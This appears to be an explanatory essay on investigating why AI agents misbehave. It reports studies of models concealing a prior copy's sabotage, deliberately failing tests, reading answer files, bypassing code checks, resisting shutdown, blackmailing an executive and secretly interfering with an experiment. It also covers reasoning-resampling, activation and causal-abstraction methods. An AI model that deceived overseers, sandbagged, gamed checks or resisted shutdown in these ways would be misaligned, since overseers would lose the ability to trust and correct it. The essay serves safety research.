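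- DeepSeek R1 takes an easy maths test and finds a note from an earlier copy of itself. The earlier copy had swapped the questions so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When a form asks whether R1 noticed anything suspicious, it answers "no" in 46.9% of runs.
- Kimi K2 Thinking has to find a secret number using hints that are wrong 30% of the time. In 76.8% of runs, it reads the answer from a file instead.
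- DeepSeek R1 takes a maths test after reading that developers will remove the skill from any model that scores above 50%, instead of deploying it. R1 fails on purpose in 60.5% of runs.
- Kimi K2 Thinking has to add an automatic check to some code, but the check blocks its work until it fixes many existing errors. In 13% of runs, it gets round the check, against its instructions.

The next table shows how edits to the first four scenarios changed the behaviour.

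| Behaviour | Edit | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning investors | The client monitors vehicles instead of people | 65% | 35% |
| Concealing the swapped questions | A whistleblowing employee swapped them | 46.9% | 7.4% |
| Reading the secret number | The hints are always right | 76.8% | 8.1% |
| Failing on purpose | The documentation reads less like an instruction to fail | 60.5% | 4.2% |

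In the fifth scenario, the rate of shortcuts fell steadily as the researchers reduced the number of errors to fix.

Before testing explanations, Singh and colleagues checked whether R1 had answered "no" because it didn't think the note counted as part of the test. They changed the note to say that the earlier copy had swapped the questions for fun, which gave R1 little reason to protect that copy. R1 then answered "no" in only 1 of 86 runs, so it had understood the question.

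The edit to the note's author supports an explanation drawn from R1's reasoning, where R1 often argued that it was the same model as the earlier copy and should act consistently with it. R1's reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in the two versions, 12.2% and 16.6%, which is evidence against the alternative that R1 simply trusted a copy of itself more than an employee. The note's wording also affected R1's behaviour. R1 concealed the swap much less often when the researchers deleted a closing line in which the earlier copy expressed hope of being understood.

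### Hidden causes and side effects

The investor warnings had several causes, and when one was removed, the others could still produce a warning. In the original scenario, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the warning rate only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for a warning, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. An investigator who tested each factor only in the original scenario would have concluded that the country didn't matter.

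The reasons Kimi K2.5 gave for changing the email were also a poor guide to how much each one mattered. When required to justify the change, it cited protecting investors in 100% of the runs with a warning, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical problem had about three times the effect of any other single edit. When asked to rank its motives, the model put human rights first, which fits the experiments better. But ethical concern alone doesn't easily explain why the model included a warning in 88% of emails to the board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords.

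After editing a scenario, the investigator has to check how the edit changed the agent's understanding of it. In a variant of the funding scenario, the company's product helped a government relocate people to make way for infrastructure. Adding a statement that everything was lawful lowered the rate of warnings from 62% to 33%, but a statement that cited particular laws lowered it only to 46%. Singh and colleagues used a language model to read the agent's reasoning and confirmed that both statements had the intended effect of making the agent more likely to describe the operations as legal. They could not explain why the vaguer statement lowered the rate of warnings more.

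For the coding shortcut, the researchers tested whether Kimi K2 Thinking had believed it should leave the errors alone. When they described the situation and asked what to do, it never recommended leaving them. It also took the shortcut steadily less often as the work got easier. Together, these results suggest that the model was avoiding effort. To look for signs that it knew the developer would object, the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking the shortcut.

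The investigators conclude that the laziness is real and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warn that they could easily be wrong. The model may have misunderstood the review option or suspected a test. Or it may have known that the developer would disapprove but been unwilling to hide what it had done.

In *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to improve another model's general maths skills, and it often copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when it had to state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post takes this as a sign of poor judgement. But the model could also tell from the repeated question that somebody cared about the answer, so a model that had known it was cheating might have stopped too.

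### A dispute about shutdown

Researchers have argued over this problem most directly in the case of models that resist shutdown. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Their behaviour varied with the strength and clarity of that instruction, and they obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message.

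After Palisade's first report, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind built their own version of the scenario and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. The reasoning often seemed to show uncertainty about whether to finish the maths or accept the shutdown, and it sometimes raised the possibility that dealing with the shutdown was the real puzzle. They then edited the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

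| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it comes before all other instructions | 100% |
| Told this, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate of resistance in each of the last three versions is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of these versions. DeepMind counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, even an attempt to hand in answers early, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. Gemini therefore did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the 93% of first-row runs counted as non-compliant.

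The DeepMind researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own scenario, it reduced resistance less than their own wording did, so wording explains some of the disagreement. The choice of models may explain more of it, since DeepMind tested three models and Palisade tested thirteen.

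Critics raised the more basic objection that removing a behaviour with an instruction doesn't show what caused it. A model might work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, prefer to avoid one, and still obey a firm enough order. We can see the problem by listing what several explanations predict for the two most informative edits.

| Explanation | Shutdown explicitly comes first | Shutdown after the task |
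|---|---|---|
| Unsure which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies |
| Prefers to finish the task, but yields to a firm order | Complies | Complies |
| Prefers to keep running for its own sake, but yields to a firm order | Complies | May resist |
| Insists on running whatever anyone says | Resists | Resists |

The models complied in both cases. This rules out the last explanation for these models in this scenario and counts somewhat against the third, but doesn't distinguish between the first two. The second is more worrying than the first because the model would be overriding an instruction it understood. DeepMind's researchers accept that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible. They claim that the scenario provides little evidence of one, which seems right.

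The remaining disagreement is mostly about how dangerous the resistance is. Nanda argues that a model that resists shutdown only to finish an assigned task is much easier to control than one with a lasting aim of its own, because developers can give it rules that override the task. A critic replied that a model can be hard to control without a lasting aim. If it works out afresh in each task that staying on would help, it will resist in many tasks, and developers can't write a rule for every harmful act that happens to be useful. Palisade's own title attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks, so neither side's argument depends on a survival instinct.

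A better test would change how useful an action is while keeping the instructions about it the same. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, does this with a pair of scenarios. The agent is allowed to take a certain action in both, but the action helps with the task in only one. If the agent takes the action more often in that scenario, the action's usefulness must be part of the reason. Similarly, if a model with unchanged instructions resisted shutdown more often when more of its task remained, confusion about the instructions would be a less convincing explanation.

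### Carrying a finding over to another model

Singh and colleagues faced a similar objection over the models that failed a maths test on purpose. R1's reasoning showed that it often took the documentation as a hint to do badly, so the researchers tried two sets of edits to remove this impression without telling the model to do well. The first removed a sentence about deployment, marked the consequences of a high score as a comment for developers, and made the documentation longer. The second moved the consequences into a list of past changes and presented them as text that still applied but that the user had not wanted the model to see.

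After these edits nearly eliminated the behaviour in R1, the researchers tried them on OpenAI's o3. Its rate of deliberate failure fell from 31.6% to 0%, and they initially concluded that neither model showed much sign of trying to preserve itself. A reader familiar with o3 objected that confusion could not explain the deliberate failures found in other experiments on that model. The reader also suspected that some combination of edits would remove almost any misbehaviour, so an investigator could always claim afterwards that the model had been confused.

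The researchers replied that they had developed the edits on R1 and applied them to o3 once, without searching for edits that worked on o3. But they agreed that the o3 result could mislead people, and that they should have either discussed the contrary evidence or left the result out.

The objection seems stronger for o3 than for R1. The edits targeted a confusion that the researchers had seen in R1's reasoning, but they did not have o3's full reasoning, so they could not check whether o3 shared it. The edits could also have worked by making the document longer and the threat easier to overlook. A model that had been failing in order to avoid the threat would then stop failing.

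### Redrawing the reasoning from a chosen sentence

Reasoning can be edited as well as the scenario. In a method called Thought Anchors, Bogdan and colleagues keep the reasoning up to a chosen sentence, let the model write the rest many times, and compare the outcomes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, use this comparison as their starting point:

```
importance of a sentence = Σ p′(outcome) × log( p′(outcome) / p(outcome) )

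p  = chance of each outcome when the sentence stays
p′ = chance of each outcome when a sentence with a
     different meaning takes its place
```

The sum runs over all the possible outcomes, and it is 0 if replacing the sentence makes no difference. Suppose the robot's reasoning contains the sentence "I am running late". It drives fast in 80% of continuations that keep the sentence and in 30% of those from which the idea of being late is absent. The importance is then

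```
0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.2) ≈ 0.58
```

Deleting the sentence once may not remove the idea, because the model can write the same thing later in other words. Suppose it does so in 80% of continuations and then drives fast as often as before. The overall rate of fast driving after the deletion is

```
0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70
```

The deletion then seems to lower the rate by only 10 percentage points, and the measured importance drops from 0.58 to 0.03. The idea is as influential as before, but these figures are low because it usually reappears after the deletion.

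Macar and colleagues therefore redraw the text each time the idea returns, and they call the number of redraws needed the idea's resilience. They then recompute the importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears. This measures the idea's effect better. But repeatedly blocking an idea can push the reasoning towards a different view of the whole problem, and the measured effect then includes those other changes.

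A replacement sentence also has to be one the model could plausibly have written at that point. In blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, to discourage the behaviour. Sentences written by hand or copied from other runs had little effect on average. Sentences the model produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Many of the repair tools described earlier insert a correction the model didn't write, which is another reason not to rule out a suspected step because a correction there failed.

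Singh and colleagues used a simpler version of the method on the secret-number task and found that the model's behaviour depended heavily on how its reasoning began. Kimi K2 Thinking read the file in 96 of 147 continuations from one opening paragraph and 63 of 167 from another. Runs in which it cheated tended to start with thoughts about the task's rules and grading instead of the search problem.

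### Does stated self-preservation cause blackmail?

In a well-known test scenario, a model working for a company learns that it faces replacement and that an executive is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive. They may write in their reasoning that their survival matters more than ethics, which seems to reveal their motive.

Macar and colleagues tested whether sentences about self-preservation affected what the model did. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations for each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation were the least resilient kind, disappearing after one to four redraws. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003. If a model blackmailed the executive about half the time, that would correspond to a difference of only two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned what to do had a larger effect.

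The researchers suggest that the statements about survival are mostly rationalisations. The evidence shows that writing them had little effect, but this doesn't rule out an effect of self-preservation itself, because a model may act on a consideration it never writes down. The importance of planning sentences is unsurprising, because a sentence that proposes a threatening email is already part of the blackmail. Such a sentence doesn't explain why the model chose that plan.

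Another of their experiments shows that something the model never mentions can still affect its answer through its reasoning. A model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer. The researchers took 40 cases where it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first part of the reasoning, and let the model finish. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible, so a search for one decisive sentence would have missed the cause.

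The same caution applies to R1's concealment of the swapped questions. Repeatedly removing sentences about the earlier copy from R1's reasoning lowered the concealment rate from 46.9% to 33.0%. Changing the author of the note lowered it to 7.4%, which is almost three times as large a reduction. Either the search for related sentences missed some of them, or much of the note's influence never appeared in the reasoning as a statement about the note's author.

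*If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses a similar test of a blackmail scenario by Hopman and colleagues. When they deleted an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%, so the instruction was a major cause in that scenario. But it may have worked by directing the model's attention to a conflict with an aim it already had, so the result doesn't settle whether the model had such an aim.

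Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has made substantial progress against misbehaviour in the original blackmail scenarios. They also describe other failures, including one in a scenario where a model works on an AI experiment it has already objected to. They ran this scenario 20 times on each of twelve models and used a language model to classify the results.

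Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, and in 11 of them it did so secretly. In 12 of the 20, it also wrote that the situation might be a test. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Models from several companies interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs. These rates are rough, since with 20 runs the 95% confidence interval around Gemini's 11 secret interventions extends from about 34% to 74%. The researchers also developed the scenario by trying it on some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results are not a fair ranking of the models.

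Lynch and colleagues judge a model's motive by what it appeared to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how it behaved in similar runs. In the Gemini run they examine most closely, the model reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert the team and that it should therefore act subtly, which is strong evidence that it did not make an innocent mistake.

Gemini's behaviour is weaker evidence of a lasting aim because the scenario supplied the objection. Gemini learned from old messages that it had opposed the experiment, much as R1 learned from a note what its earlier copy had done. Attributing the old objections to a colleague instead would test whether Gemini was trying to be consistent with its supposed past.

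### Reading activations and changing them

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. An investigator can read or change them, and each method provides a different kind of evidence.

Reading a model's activations can show that it represents something it hasn't written. If the robot's activations indicate that a worker is ahead, the information had reached the model, but the model might not have used it when choosing a speed. The investigator can test this by changing the activations, either by adding a pattern associated with some concept (steering) or by copying in activations from another run (activation patching). If the robot slows down after the investigator strengthens "worker ahead", that representation can affect its speed. However, the change may also put the model into an internal state that no ordinary input would produce, so the size of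 the effect may be misleading.

Researchers can use an estimate that takes little compute to choose which changes to test. OpenAI studied a model whose training on inaccurate health information had caused wider misbehaviour. To find internal features that might be responsible, the researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to answers that showed the misbehaviour and to answers that did not, then compared the two. They treated this estimate only as a proxy for causation. They then checked the selected features separately by steering the model with them and grading its new answers.

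In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured how much activation readings help explain behaviour that nobody planted. Their automated system, CHIVE, draws 30 responses to each of many prompts, most of them from real conversations. A language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, and another agent tests possible causes by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and drawing new responses after each. An independent judge reviews how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

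In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma said the range was 2 to 9. When the system renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30. It had relied on the misleading names instead of following the arithmetic.

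The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction test. A language model reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit changes the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the measured rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. With 30 responses each for the original and edited versions, a 50-point difference would almost never occur by chance. "No change" means only that there was no large change, because an edit that lowered the true rate from 50% to 25% would still be counted as making no difference about one time in five.

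Some of the predictors could also use one of three tools to read the activations of the model under study. One answers questions about activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third breaks them into labelled features. None of the tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies, and attempts to get more out of the tools did not change it.

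The tools sometimes helped. For Gemma's mistake, one of them indicated that the model was representing a random whole number between `min` and `max`, which pointed to the right cause. In other cases, the output missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. It usually mentioned the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the conversation, without linking them as cause and effect. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

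The test doesn't measure how useful steering and patching are. It excluded them because a predictor that could intervene could come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as deceiving a grader, may have clearer internal representations. Investigators tend to use activation readings when they can't run the experiment, or to find out what a model believed, which can be valuable in itself. Even so, the researchers advise treating causal claims based on these readings as only suggestive.

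Claims about a model's beliefs often imply claims about what caused its behaviour. For example, a developer may write in a safety report that a model regarded its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it regarded doing so as illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing this by changing the prompt or the activations, though they acknowledge that it is often hard to design a change that affects only the suspected cause.

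## What goes wrong when the model is simplified

An analyst who investigates a run relies on a simulator that leaves out most of the world and a causal model that leaves out most of the simulator. For example, the robot's equations have no variable for its tyres, and the simulated warehouse may contain a worker who never steps aside. The analyst can check the causal model by running the simulator, but needs outside evidence to check the simulator itself.

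### Removing the floor from the robot's model

Suppose the analyst doesn't realise that the floor matters. In the logs, a robot that drives fast in the short aisle hits the worker in 30% of runs, so the analyst drops W and treats the 30% as chance:

```
C = 1 if S = 1, F = 1 and U₂ < 0.3, otherwise 0
```

U₂ is the same random number that determined whether the floor was wet or dry. In this model it is an unnamed source of randomness that affects the run only after the robot has chosen its speed. The chance of a safe run, V, then falls as follows.

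```
floor replaced by its average
  start            1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.88
  short aisle      1 − 0.5 × 0.3       = 0.85    drop 0.03    3%
  drives fast      1 − 0.3             = 0.70    drop 0.15   17%
  hits the worker                        0       drop 0.70   80%

floor assumed always wet
  start            1 − 0.8 × 0.5       = 0.60
  short aisle      1 − 0.5             = 0.50    drop 0.10   17%
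  drives fast                            0       drop 0.50   83%
```

Averaging the floor out of the model cuts the speed's share of the loss from 57% to 17% and leaves 80% to chance that the model cannot explain, even though the robot's behaviour is the same. In the full model, the floor is already wet when the robot speeds up, so speeding up makes the collision certain. In the simplified model, there is still a 70% chance that nothing happens. Averaging the floor away has the same effect as moving it to the end of the order, and the three drops match the row of the Shapley table that fixed the aisle, then the speed, then the floor.

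An analyst who assumes the floor is wet attributes 83% of the failure to speed. If the analyst instead assumes the floor is always dry, V stays at 1 and no value of the luck variable produces a collision.

The dry-floor model cannot reproduce the original failure, and the wet-floor model predicts collisions in 40% of runs instead of 12%. The averaged model reproduces the failure and matches the overall collision rate. It also correctly predicts the effect of forcing an aisle or a speed, and under it the aisle and the speed are still but-for causes of this collision. Its only faults are that it omits the floor as a possible cause and does not divide the loss correctly.

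The analyst can find the fault by restoring the simulator to the moment after the robot has sped up and running branches with fresh random numbers. The averaged model predicts a collision in 30% of these branches, but the robot collides in all of them because the restored floor is wet. If a model attributes much of the variation in outcomes to chance, that is therefore a reason to look for a missing variable.

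### When the missing variable also affects the agent

The averaged model did so well because the robot could not see the floor. Suppose it can, and that in the short aisle it drives fast on 20% of wet floors and 80% of dry ones. Most of the fast runs are then on dry floors:

```
P(wet | fast) = 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.10
```

A model that omits the floor, fitted to these logs, predicts that a fast robot in the short aisle hits the worker 10% of the time. If somebody forces the robot to drive fast regardless of the floor's condition, it actually hits the worker 30% of the time. The floor is a confounder because it affects both the speed and the outcome, and a model that omits a confounder can be wrong about interventions on the variables it keeps.

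In the grass-sand maze, Déletang and colleagues deliberately included an unobserved confounder in their causal model to represent whatever made the floor type and the pill's position go together. They could still measure the pill's effect because the simulator let them move the pill independently of everything else. An investigator can catch this fault by predicting the result of a new intervention and then carrying out that intervention, whereas more logs of ordinary runs would only make the wrong estimate of 10% more precise.

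### Adding a variable can reverse a verdict

The choice of variables affects verdicts of actual cause more than it affects averages. In the run with two robots, the verdict on each robot depended on whether the model included variables for which robot hit the worker.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, draw a general rule from the same reversal in the case of two rock-throwers. To support the claim that one event caused an outcome and its backup did not, a model needs a variable that would have had a different value if the backup had caused the outcome. Lawyers supply such a variable when they show, for example, that the fatal bullet entered from the left. For the two robots, the variable could be which bumper has the dent.

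Each variable also needs the right set of values. Suppose a single variable records which robot hit the worker, with the values "first" and "second". It has no value for "neither", so the worker is hit in the model no matter what else changes. Halpern and Hitchcock give a similar example in which a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers always obey the major if the two disagree. If the model allows only an order to march or no order, it cannot represent that rule, because it has no value for a contrary order. An analyst studying an agent with conflicting instructions from its developer and its user could easily make the same mistake.

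Can more detail keep changing the answer? Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that under the 2005 definition it can do so forever, even if each new variable leaves all the relations among the old ones intact. The bodyguard who puts an antidote in unpoisoned coffee shows how this works:

1. With variables only for the antidote and the drinker's survival, the antidote is not a cause, because the drinker survives either way.
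2. A new variable represents an assassin who had poison and decided not to use it. The definition lets us suppose that he did use it, and then survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote becomes a cause.
3. Another variable records whether the antidote neutralised any poison. It did not, and the antidote stops being a cause.
4. A second possible assassin makes it a cause again, and so on.

Halpern finds the result disconcerting but doesn't think it matters much in practice, since most features we have overlooked would make a difference only in very abnormal circumstances. He shows that adding detail cannot turn a single event that is not a cause into one if we also rule out comparisons with situations less normal than the actual one and treat any departure of the new variables from their actual course as abnormal. A combination of events can still become a cause, but it cannot stop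 being a cause and then become one again.

That assumption is doubtful in a failure investigation, since an analyst often adds a variable precisely because it had an unusual value. To apply the theorem to the warehouse floor, we would have to regard a dry floor as less normal than a wet one.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest a more practical standard, which is to trust a verdict once adding more variables stops changing it. They suspect that adding a step along an existing route from cause to effect, such as a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire, should not change the verdict, but that adding a new route might. An analyst with limited time should therefore first add variables for possible backups and for whether each one acted.

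### When intervening and simplifying can change places

A simplified model can also merge variables instead of dropping them. Suppose the analyst replaces the aisle and the floor with one variable, G, which is 1 if the robot is on a wet floor. Then G = S × W and C = G × F. To see whether this model is sound, we can dry the floor in the observed run and go from the detailed model to the simple one by two routes:

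```
intervene, then simplify:   S=1, W=0, F=1, C=0   becomes   G=0, F=1, C=0
simplify, then intervene:   G=1, F=1, C=1   with do(G = 0)   gives   G=0, F=1, C=0
```

Both routes end in the same place. A simplified model is an exact causal abstraction if this happens for every permitted intervention and every value of the luck. The condition is due to earlier work that Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, review and extend. In their notation, τ simplifies a state and ω translates an intervention:

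```
τ( detailed model under intervention i ) = simple model under ω(i)
```

An intervention that forces the robot into the short aisle but leaves the floor unchanged sets only half of G, so it has no translation in the simple model. Beckers and colleagues let the modeller exclude such interventions from the permitted set, but we then cannot use the simple model to decide whether to change the route or dry the floor.

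Now suppose the analyst also wants to know whether the box arrives late, and that taking the long aisle makes it late. The box arrives on time if G is set to 0 by drying the floor, but late if G is set to 0 by sending the robot down the long aisle, so do(G = 0) no longer has a single effect on delivery time. The merger is therefore sound for explaining collisions but not delays.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) states the general rule that two values in a detailed model can be merged into one value in a simplified model only if they have the same downstream effects. Total cholesterol breaks this rule because it adds together one type that raises the rate of heart disease and another that lowers it. Investigations of language models can break it too. In the experiments on warnings to investors, a general statement that the company's operations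 were lawful had a larger effect than one citing particular laws. A simplified model with one variable for "the operations appear lawful" would treat both statements as the same, so no single value for the variable's effect would be correct.

Such mergers are often unavoidable, and Xia and Bareinboim propose a way to live with them. They treat the simple intervention as a random choice among the detailed ones and move the lost detail into the luck. In their example, claims under one cheap insurance plan succeed with probability 0.9 and claims under another with probability 0.1. One company offers the better plan to 80% of its cheap customers, and another offers it to 20%. If each company keeps its present mix, the chance of success on "a cheap plan" is

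```
first company:    0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
second company:   0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
```

These answers are well defined, but they stop being true if either company changes its mix. Averaging over the floor is a special case of the same method, in which the whole variable is treated as luck. Its predictions also hold only while 30% of floors are wet.

### Measuring how far off a simplified model is

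Exact abstractions are rare. Beckers and colleagues use the example of El Niño, where climate scientists summarise detailed maps of wind and sea temperature in two simple variables. Many wind maps share the same value of the wind variable but don't all lead to exactly the same value of the temperature variable. An analyst then has to measure the error, and there are several reasonable ways to do it.

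In the late-box example, suppose that when staff keep the robot off a wet floor, they dry the floor 75% of the time, which causes no delay, and reroute the robot down the long aisle 25% of the time, which causes a delay of 4 minutes. The simple model can predict only one delay for do(G = 0), whichever they do.

| Predicted delay | Largest error | Average error | Chance of an error of 3 minutes or more |
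|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 25% |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 25% |
| 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 0% |

The model with the smallest average error has the largest possible error. Beckers and colleagues define several measures of error. The strictest takes the worst case over every intervention and every value of the luck. Others average over the luck, or count how often the error exceeds a chosen limit. The measures can also weight each detailed intervention by how likely someone is to carry it out. Without these weights, a thermostat model would have to cover a room that averages 70°F because one corner is scorching and the rest is frozen.

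For questions about safety, I would not let the average decide by itself.

 Four minutes' delay is harmless, but if the rare detailed intervention were the one that injured somebody, the average would hide it.

The analyst's choice of interventions also matters. Beckers and colleagues allow changes to several variables at once, because some models differ only under such changes. In the run with two robots, a model in which the worker gets hit whatever anyone does is correct when the analyst only slows the first robot or only removes the second, since neither change saves him. The analyst can find the mistake only by making both changes together.

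Newer papers widen the range of tests. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) keeps the worst-case approach, defining the error as the largest gap between the two routes over all choices of which simple variables to set and which to observe. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) also combines errors across environments with different luck. This would reveal the error from averaging over wet and dry floors, because in a warehouse where 60% of floors are wet, a robot forced to drive fast in the short aisle has a collision rate of 0.6, not the predicted 0.3. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) groups all the omitted variables under a placeholder so that tests can intervene on them. For the robot, this means wetting and drying the floor even though the simple model has no floor variable.

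### A simulation can reproduce a crash for the wrong reason

All these measures rely on the simulator being accurate. Four checks can show whether it is: reproducing the original failure, varying uncertain settings, predicting the result of a new intervention, and confirming a fix outside the simulator.

Suppose a real robot started braking 2 metres from a real worker and hit him. Its stopping distance depends on its speed v, the delay before the brakes act, and the friction μ between wheels and floor:

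```
stopping distance = v × delay + v² / (2 × μ × 9.81)
```

A slippery floor and slow brakes can both explain the collision.

| Explanation | Fast (3 m/s), as in the accident | Slow (1.5 m/s) | Fast, on a dry floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor (μ = 0.2), no delay | 2.29 m | 0.57 m | 0.76 m |
| Dry floor (μ = 0.6), delay of 0.5 s | 2.26 m | 0.94 m | 2.26 m |

Both simulations reproduce the accident, so that result doesn't show which one is right. In both, driving slowly would have saved the worker, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which simulation is correct. Drying the floor would have helped in only one of them. One braking test on a dry floor, with nobody in the way, will show which simulation is right about the floor.

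Varying the settings shows which conclusions depend on a guess. If the floor was wet and its friction could have been anything from 0.15 to 0.30, the fast robot stops in 3.06 m at one end of the range and 1.53 m at the other, where it misses the worker. The slow robot always stops within 0.76 m. (The accident itself narrows the range. If the brakes acted at once, the friction must have been below about 0.23.)

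Road-safety researchers face the same problem with real crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In 91 simulations, they replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's driving software. The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of 39 crashes and made another 10% less severe.

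The result for drivers who started the conflict is more robust than the result for responding drivers, because software that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights would remove many of these conflicts whatever the exact timing. The result for responding drivers depends more on details of the reconstruction. At 15 metres per second, an error of half a second moves a car by 7.5 metres. Rerunning each crash over the plausible range of speeds and timings would show how many crashes the software only narrowly avoided. These reruns could not reveal new crashes that the software might cause, since the study started only from crashes that human drivers had. Finding those would require evidence from real roads.

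### Errors that grow from step to step

Some simulators are neural networks trained on recorded runs to predict the next state from the current state and action. The analyst runs branches inside the network, and small errors add up. If each prediction is right with probability 0.99, the probability that 50 in a row are all right is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. In practice the errors can be worse, because after one error the network has to predict from a state unlike any in its training data.

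The learned simulator's errors matter more when an analyst searches for a fix, because the search tends to find them. Suppose an analyst tries 40 changes that would not have prevented the failure, and the simulator independently has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a success for each one. The probability that at least one change wrongly appears to work is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Reproducing the original failure is weak evidence that a learned simulator is accurate, because it may have memorised that run. A better test is whether it can predict the effects of interventions that were absent from its training data. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) trains fast replacements for simulations of many interacting individuals to match the original simulation under interventions. In its experiments, this worked better than training on observations alone. Training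 on observations alone could fail in the grass-sand maze, where a network that had seen agent A only in ordinary mazes could predict the agent's choices perfectly from the pill's position, but would be wrong about half the time once somebody moved the pill.

Conclusions are most likely to hold despite the simplification when they come from short branches that start at a recorded state close to the failure. For a long branch, the analyst should rerun at least the promising fixes in the original simulator, if there is one.

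### Simulated customers and impossible histories

A language-model agent's environment often includes people, and a simulator replaces them with another language model or a script. Suppose the customer-support agent wrongly grants 10% of refund requests. If the simulated customer accepts the first refusal, the simulated failure rate is 10%, but if real customers ask up to three times and each request independently has the same chance, the real rate is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. An imitation refund tool that approves everything can also make the simulation overstate losses, because the real tool might have rejected the refund.

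If the agent granted this refund at the first request, the claim that it wouldn't have done so without the hidden instruction in that message can still be correct despite both faults. But an estimate of how often customers get improper refunds would be unreliable. Reproducing the recorded run doesn't reveal either fault, because the simulator only has to repeat what the customer and tool did up to the failure. The analyst can vary how persistent the simulated customer is and which errors the tool returns, and compare the results with logs of real conversations.

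An experiment can also create a situation that no run would produce, such as a corrected history paired with a folder that is still missing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such a pairing "off-support". It supports conclusions only about the effect of the text. To avoid this problem, the analyst can branch before the mistake or change the history and the state together so that they agree.

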